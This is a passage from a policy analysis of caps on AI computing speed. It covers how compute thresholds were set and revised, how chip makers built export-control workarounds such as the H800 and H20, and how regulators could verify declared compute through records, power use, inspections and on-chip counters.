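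The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that using more computation while a model answers also improves its capabilities. A speed limit slows this computation but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a hard problem takes 10^20 FLOP of reasoning. At 20 percent utilisation, sixteen H100s would solve it in about nine hours, and a cluster at Aguirre's cap would take five seconds. If a better method later cut the reasoning to 10^19 FLOP, the sixteen chips would need less than an hour.

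Heim reports that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. He and Leonie Koessler suggest that regulators set training thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. The same margin would reduce the MIRI draft's speed limit from sixteen H100s to fewer than two.

Faster hardware creates pressure to raise the limit. A machine that runs at 10^18 FLOP/s doesn't become more dangerous when its price falls, but more people own one. Sixteen H100-equivalents already have less total TPP than two Rubin chips. Aguirre expects his limits to cover smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually individual chips. The AI industry would also want a higher limit. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so a developer who wants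 its training runs to take no longer than before needs machines about five times as fast each year.

### Whether compute thresholds are worth having

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds, as governments have written them, are likely to fail. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Llama-3 with 8 billion weights easily outperforms the older Falcon with 180 billion, and Hooker credits better data and training methods for many such results. Researchers have also been poor at predicting which abilities will appear as models grow, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is set at the right level. A vague definition of FLOP also lets companies count their compute in ways that keep them under the threshold.

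Her comparisons of model size are weaker evidence than they look. Training compute depends on both the number of weights and the amount of text, and developers often train small models on a lot of text. The gap in compute between Llama-3 and Falcon is therefore smaller than the gap in weights.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism. They call training compute a crude proxy for risk and expect thresholds to need regular changes. But they argue that a regulator needs an easy way to decide which models to examine, and should then use tests of the model itself to decide what its developer must do. A developer knows its training compute before training starts, but can test capabilities only once a model exists. They cite the European Union's AI Act, which lets a developer whose model exceeds the threshold show that it doesn't pose a systemic risk.

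Much of the disagreement depends on what happens when a system exceeds the threshold. A badly placed threshold wastes some work if the developer only has to report and run tests, but if the law forbids the model, it could block a harmless system, and no later test would correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore supports Aguirre's reporting tier much better than his ban. The MIRI draft's speed limit is also closer to a filter than a ban, because a cluster above it may keep running under inspection.

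Both sides are discussing total training compute, and some of their arguments apply better than others to a limit on speed. Hooker objects that training totals leave out the computation a model uses while it answers. A speed limit on hardware covers that computation, so it partly meets her objection. Her doubts about prediction are more serious for a speed limit, because you can't tell from a machine's speed which model it runs or for how long.

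Some of the advantages that Heim and Koessler list for thresholds on total training compute are stronger for limits on speed. A regulator can know a cluster's peak speed as soon as the owner orders the chips, before anyone plans a training run. Their claim that thresholds are hard to avoid is weaker for speed, because a developer who halves the speed can get the same model by training for twice as long. Cutting total training compute usually produces a less capable model, so avoiding that threshold also reduces the risk.

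The second stage of the filter also has to change. A cluster has no fixed capabilities to test, because its owner can load a different model at any time. A regulator would instead have to examine what the cluster is running, and examine it again whenever that changed.

### How American export limits have changed

American export controls are the longest-running attempt by a government to keep a limit on computing speed up to date, and they show how quickly chip makers respond to such a limit.

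The government often had to raise thresholds based on Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), the score used from 1991 to 2006, because ordinary computers kept catching up with them. For exports to countries such as China and Russia, it raised the licensing threshold from 28,000 MTOPS to 85,000 in early 2001, and to 190,000 a year later. CTP's replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counted only 64-bit arithmetic, so it was a poor measure of AI chips.

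In October 2022 BIS therefore introduced a separate test for AI chips. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it scored at least 4,800, measured in trillions of operations per second times bit length, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. BIS included the second condition to target chips that could work together in a large cluster.

NVIDIA soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. The table gives the chips' ratings. Performance density, in the last column, became part of the rules in 2023.

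| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | 6.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 | 19.4 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | 2.9 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 | 19.4 |

The H800 kept all of the H100's arithmetic speed in FP16 and needed no licence, although its score was more than three times the limit. The rule covered only chips that met both its conditions, one on arithmetic score and one on link speed. A chip maker could therefore avoid the rule by failing either condition, and slowing the links did less harm to the chip than slowing its arithmetic. Executive Order 14110's test for clusters had the same weakness a year later.

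In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link condition and adopted TPP. It also added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area,

where the applicable die area is the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic silicon, counting only silicon made with modern non-planar transistors. The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or 19.4.

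The performance density threshold stops a manufacturer from avoiding the TPP limit by selling smaller chips. If NVIDIA cut an H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the limit of 4,800. The rule would still cover them, because it also applies to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, and each would have a density of 19.4. If the design were cut into ten equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,582 and fall outside the rule, but the buyer would have to connect far more chips to get the same total.

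A less strict tier covers data-centre chips with lower scores. It applies to chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just below the 2,400 and 3.2 thresholds. It used the H100's large die with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled, which lowered the TPP without reducing the area.

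The H20 was good at inference because of its memory bandwidth, which neither TPP nor performance density measures. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that the H20 needed a licence, although the chip was still below the published limits. That summer the government agreed to issue licences.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January 2026, set a TPP limit of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s. Exporters to China and Macau still need a licence for chips below both limits, such as the H200, but officials now review these applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. They still presume refusal for faster chips such as the B200, which has a TPP of 36,000.

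The new TPP figure is more than four times the 2023 figure of 4,800. It appears to be based on chips already on sale rather than on an estimate of danger, since the rule names AMD's MI325X as an example and that chip has a TPP of 20,919. The memory limit addresses the gap that the H20 exposed, although the H20 itself falls well below it.

The rule also makes it harder to design a chip to fall just under the limits. Case-by-case review is open only to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the exporter has to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. A new B200 with its TPP reduced to 20,999 wouldn't qualify. The exporter must also show that shipments of the chip to China and Macau don't exceed half of those to American customers, so the controls now restrict quantity as well as speed.

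A safety limit on the total speed of a cluster would avoid some of these problems, because an owner would gain nothing by replacing one large chip with ten small ones that add up to the same speed. But owners would still have an incentive to reduce whatever the rule measures while keeping the capabilities it ignores.

### Who may change the number

| Rule or proposal | Who changes the number | How |
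|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | The Commerce Secretary, after consulting other departments and the head of national intelligence | As needed, on a regular basis |
| EU AI Act (training totals only) | The European Commission | By delegated act, to reflect the state of the art |
| American export controls | BIS | By a rule that can take effect at once |
| Aguirre | A new international agency, in discussion with member states | Down to offset better algorithms, up if safety improves |
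| Hooker (training totals only) | Nobody, for routine changes | A formula based on the models released each year |

BIS can act the fastest. Its January 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication, without a public comment period. BIS also put its 2022 rule into force before asking for comments, and then received 43 responses on 78 topics. Some companies wanted more time to prepare, but BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Even so, more than a year passed between the 2022 rule and the one that closed the loophole that allowed H800 sales to China.

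The Commission's procedure is slower because the European Parliament and member states can object to a delegated act. Heim and Koessler also criticize the AI Act's guidance on when to change the threshold. It lists better algorithms and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons, but more efficient hardware makes a training run cheaper without making the resulting model more capable. They would add better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in how well society can protect itself. Better knowledge might justify raising a threshold that regulators had first set low as a precaution.

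They recommended checking the American order's threshold at least every couple of months. They also describe thresholds that move automatically, such as a training threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used to train the largest model at any given time. Hooker proposes setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year. Either formula would work as a reporting rule for speed, because the regulator would always hear about the fastest machines, but it would be useless as a cap, because the limit would rise whenever the industry built something faster.

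A number set by treaty is the hardest to change, because states that benefit from the current one can delay a decision. The MIRI draft allows changes to its thresholds, and Aguirre would have the agency agree on them with the member states. In either case, if the number stays the same during a deadlock, better algorithms weaken the limit every year.

Drafters could reverse this by making the limit fall on a schedule unless the members vote to stop it. States that wanted a looser limit would then have to win the vote. But a limit of sixteen H100s that halved each year would reach one chip after four years, and it still would not have kept up with the threefold yearly gain in the 2024 estimate. Any further cut would subject single chips in ordinary workstations to inspection.

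## Checking a declared figure

Suppose an operator declares one data centre with 6,000 H100s. A regulator can check the building in many ways, from reading sales records to opening the servers. It is much harder to check that the operator has no chips anywhere else.

In April 2026, Ansari rated twenty hardware-based ways of governing AI by readiness. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that only engineering work remains. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" covers ideas that nobody has a clear way to build. The table gives the ratings for the main checks.

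| Method | What it measures | What it can't show | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and trade records | Chips sold, by model and buyer | Where the chips are now | Deployable for trade data, near-term for a register of individual chips |
| Location checks | How far a chip can be from a known server | Chips that are offline | Near-term |
| Electricity use | The site's total load | Which chips use the power, and for what | Deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI |
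| Software that classifies workloads | Patterns in power use and network traffic | The calculation itself | Deployable if the operator cooperates, near-term if it might cheat |
| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | Operations performed | Chips without such counters | Requires R&D |
| Inspection | Chips, cables and settings at the site | Other sites, and changes between visits | Deployable |

### Records and counts

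Sales records are the easiest evidence to get because the seller already has them. Under the November 2026 rule, American-owned companies can receive advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without the new country licence if the exporter reports the shipments every month. *BIS Targets Remote Access To Advanced Computing* (K&L Gates, 2026) lists what the reports must contain, including the product, its TPP, the quantity and the end users. Multiplying each product's TPP by its quantity gives a total before anyone visits a site.

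Sales records become less reliable as chips change hands. ChinaTalk reports that the US government has confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of NVIDIA chips. Sales records could show those purchases, but not who ended up using the chips.

Epoch AI has tried to trace the world's AI chips from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but located facilities holding only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Of the 4.5 million chips without an identified owner, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

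A registry could track each chip by its serial number from manufacture to destruction. The small number of factories makes this easier. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories made chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023.

The registry could also include location checks. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip whose reply arrives two milliseconds after the challenge was sent can't be more than about 200 kilometres away. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. The method can show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but it can't distinguish two neighbouring buildings. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. The result is valid only if the reply comes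 from the chip being checked.

An inspector can check the figure more directly by counting the chips and multiplying by their rated peak. For 6,000 H100s, this gives 5.9 × 10^18 operations per second in FP16. Misidentifying the chips usually causes a larger error than miscounting them. If the chips were actually the PCIe version of the H100, the total would be 4.5 × 10^18, and if they were Rubins, it would be 2.4 × 10^19.

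The inspector doesn't have to open all 750 of the site's eight-chip servers. If one server in twenty held faster chips than the operator declared, the chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of 60 would be about

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 percent.

The inspector has to choose the sample, since the operator could otherwise pick 60 honest servers.

### Checking the figure against electricity use

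Electricity use provides a check that doesn't depend on the operator's own paperwork. The rough figure from Koopmanschap and Barten is 10 MW for 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt per chip. At full power the chips themselves take 7 MW, which leaves 3 MW for cooling, networking and the rest of the servers. The expected load is

site power = number of chips × power per chip, including its share of other equipment.

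The operator's 6,000 H100s should therefore draw about 6 MW. If the utility's records show 10 MW at peak, the declaration leaves 4 MW unexplained, enough for another 4,000 H100s. That would justify an inspection, but it wouldn't prove a violation, because the site might have inefficient cooling or many ordinary servers.

A reading of 6 MW wouldn't prove the declaration true either, because an owner can lower each chip's power limit. With a limit of 500 watts per chip, and other equipment still using 300 watts per chip, 6 MW would run 7,500 H100s. Their rated peak would be 25 percent above the declared figure, even though each chip would run more slowly than usual.

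Newer chips do more operations with the same electricity. The table below shows how many of each chip a 10 MW site could hold, assuming round figures for power per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The last two columns convert these counts into H100-equivalents, first by the chips' FP16 rate and then by their highest TPP.

| Chip | Assumed power per chip | Chips at 10 MW | H100-equivalents, FP16 | H100-equivalents, highest TPP |
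|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 kW | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2 kW | 5,000 | 12,600 | 12,600 |
| Rubin | 3 kW | 3,300 | 13,500 | 29,500 |

An inspector who assumed that a site full of Rubins held H100s would underestimate its computing power by about a quarter in FP16 and about two thirds by TPP. The inspector therefore needs to know the chip model for the electricity figure to be of much use, and can usually learn the model from sales records or a short visit.

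Electricity use also doesn't reveal what the chips are doing. Ansari notes that climate simulations and financial models can produce similar loads, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power data. Cryptocurrency mines run steadily day and night too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. Utility records may also miss a data centre that generates its own power.

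### Network measurements, chip counters and inspection

Network measurements can show which machines work together, and so whether 6,000 chips are one system or several. These measurements are of little use from outside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a training run's heavy traffic stays on the internal network, while traffic to the outside is modest and intermittent.

The monitors therefore have to go inside. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that technicians could add to existing hardware. These would record each chip's energy use and communication over time and detect tampering, but they couldn't show what the chip was calculating.

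Ansari reports that software classifiers using such data have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Even with honest operators, 95 percent accuracy could mean many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software is right 95 percent of the time about both training runs and other jobs, it would flag nine or ten training runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false.

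Counters on the chip are more precise, and an H100 already has them for floating-point operations, memory use, link traffic and power. But they measure achieved throughput, so a low reading may come from a large cluster that is mostly idle. They are also poor evidence if the operator is dishonest because, according to Ansari, chip makers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

The H100 can also produce a signed report about the software it is running, which an outsider can verify without seeing the developer's data. In the versions Ansari reviewed, this feature didn't support jobs spread over several chips, so it couldn't verify a large training run.

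Inspectors can combine these methods by comparing serial numbers with sales records, tracing the cables and running a short test at full speed. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand access at short notice.

Ansari finds no technical obstacle to ordinary inspections, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Auditing experts whose work he cites think the most demanding kind of audit, with destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, isn't feasible yet. States may also refuse inspections. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts, such as a site's location or computing capacity, could reveal other strategic secrets.

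### Why finding hidden sites fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. For each method, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the computing limit at which the method stops working. For example, a search method that finds sites with 100,000 chips may be useless for enforcing a limit of 1,000 chips.

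They conclude that as the limit falls, finding undeclared chips is the first task to become impossible. A lower limit makes monitoring declared sites more expensive because there are more of them, but inspectors know where the chips are and can cut a building's power as a last resort. New chips are also fairly easy to track for now, because TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

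People who search for hidden sites lack this advantage. They rely mainly on signs of size, such as cooling equipment and power use, and a lower limit means they must look for smaller sites among many more buildings. The table applies the rough figure of one kilowatt per H100 to the proposed limits.

| Limit | H100s | Site power | What a searcher would have to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s (Aguirre, ban) | 101,000 | 101 MW | A very large site that is difficult to conceal |
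| 10^19 FLOP/s (Miotti, ban) | 10,100 | 10 MW | A modest building with unusually large cooling equipment |
| 10^18 FLOP/s (Aguirre, reports) | 1,010 | 1 MW | A building with cooling like a hotel's or hospital's |
| 10^17 FLOP/s (Miotti, licence) | 101 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container |
| 16 H100s (MIRI draft) | 16 | 16 kW | Two servers |

Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large chiller plants. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with this much cooling equipment stands out in a satellite image. A site with 100 H100s can use packaged air-conditioning units, which 43 percent of US commercial buildings have.

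Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellite searches reliably find sites above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. The evidence comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, whose classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The sample is too small to establish where detection starts to fail, and it includes no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than public researchers.

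More efficient chips make the search harder even if the limit stays the same. Measured by highest TPP, about 1,130 Rubin chips are equivalent to 10,000 H100s. At 3 kW each, they would use 3.4 MW, which is close to the power use of the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed.

Electricity records are not enough to check a declared figure. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. In the United States alone, millions of mid-sized businesses could have a steady load of 0.1 MW without attracting attention. Whistleblowers might help, but small sites have few employees who could come forward.

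All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that owners could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They expect that further tracing of ownership records would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, so a hidden cluster couldn't be larger than roughly that. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they would be enough for almost ten clusters at Aguirre's ban threshold or 62,500 at MIRI's limit.

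Finding hidden chips gets easier if governments track every new chip, because the hidden stock then can't grow. Inspectors would need to find only the chips that already existed when the agreement began.

### Chips that report or limit their own speed

Reliable counters built into every chip would make declarations much easier to check. Ansari compares three designs:

- **Many small locks.** The chip contains thousands of tiny security circuits, each with an allowance of authorised computation. A circuit shuts down the part of the chip it controls when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand such circuits, with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, would use at most 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Their weakness is physical exposure, since no single protective case surrounds them.
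- **A separate guard processor.** A second processor in a tamper-proof case monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. It is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
- **Adapted counters.** The manufacturer adds limits to the counters that chips already have. This is the cheapest design and the weakest against a determined operator.

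He suggests adapted counters for domestic rules, where operators mostly cooperate, and guard processors for treaties.

An allowance limits the total number of operations, so it can limit speed only if it refills at regular intervals. An allowance of 10^18 operations per hour would hold an H100 to an average of 2.8 × 10^14 operations per second, 28 percent of its FP16 peak. The chip could still run at full speed for the first 17 minutes of every hour, so a real speed limit would need a much shorter interval.

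Capping each chip's performance doesn't cap the cluster's, because the owner can add more chips. Some proposals therefore limit the links between chips. One idea, which began with a BIS request for comments, would let chips communicate quickly within an authorised group but limit them to less than 1 gigabyte per second outside it. Ansari rates communication limits built into chips as speculative and external limits on cluster size as near-term.

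Link limits may also have little effect on training that needs little communication. One gigabyte per second is more than 200 times the average that each of INTELLECT-1's servers needed.

Chips could also require a licence that the regulator renews periodically. Ansari describes a scheme from a RAND report in which a chip whose licence expired would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance. RAND compares this with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features of a processor after the sale. The scheme is politically difficult because whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's chips.

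Countries can't count on having any of these designs soon. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop counters suitable for regulation, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. A treaty that started from scratch would therefore need other checks for about five and a half to eight years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether such hardware could work between rival states. Experts' views ranged from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

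People may disagree partly because they have different standards of security in mind. Ansari argues that chips don't have to resist every attack. It could be enough for inspectors to be able to detect tampering afterwards, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. That is an easier engineering problem, but it works only if inspectors can return to examine the chips and governments act on what they find.

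### Checking the customer

The American rule of November 2026 depends on who uses the chips, so companies have to investigate one another's customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers include companies from China or the other restricted countries. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. A supplier that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient that it would need a licence to provide such customers with more than 12 million TPP.

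The data centre's own checks must cover direct and indirect ownership, according to National Law Review. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also applies to customers from other countries if they train or provide models for restricted companies. WilmerHale notes that even an operator that had no part in importing the hardware may need a licence if the use of its chips changes. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence.

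BIS had already set a similar condition for direct sales to China. Its January 2026 rule requires the company receiving the chips to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

These duties shift much of the work from government inspectors to companies, and a data centre that won't answer may lose its supply of chips. But the supplier mostly sees documents the data centre prepared from what its customers told it. Legal 500 advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract. A customer may not want to answer, and the data centre may be unable to verify any answer it gives.

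Suppose a Malaysian data centre with 2,000 H100s rents 800 of them to a reseller in Singapore. Inspectors can count the chips, the power meter should show about 2 MW, and network monitors might show that the 800 chips work together. None of these checks identifies the reseller's customers. If they are Chinese companies, the data centre is providing 12.7 million TPP to restricted customers and needs a licence, but if they are Indonesian, the figure is zero. A takeover could move the data centre across the threshold without any physical change that an inspector could detect.

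The exemption for recommendation systems makes the check even harder, because the data centre's operator also has to know which program each customer runs. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which operates the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance could use the same kind of chip to recommend videos or to train a chatbot, and electricity use and chip counts can't show which it is doing.

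A data centre's power capacity is also no longer a useful guide to whether suppliers should investigate it. According to National Law Review, BIS guidance from May 2025 had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 MW. At one kilowatt per H100, the new threshold corresponds to less than 0.8 MW, so suppliers also have to investigate much smaller data centres.
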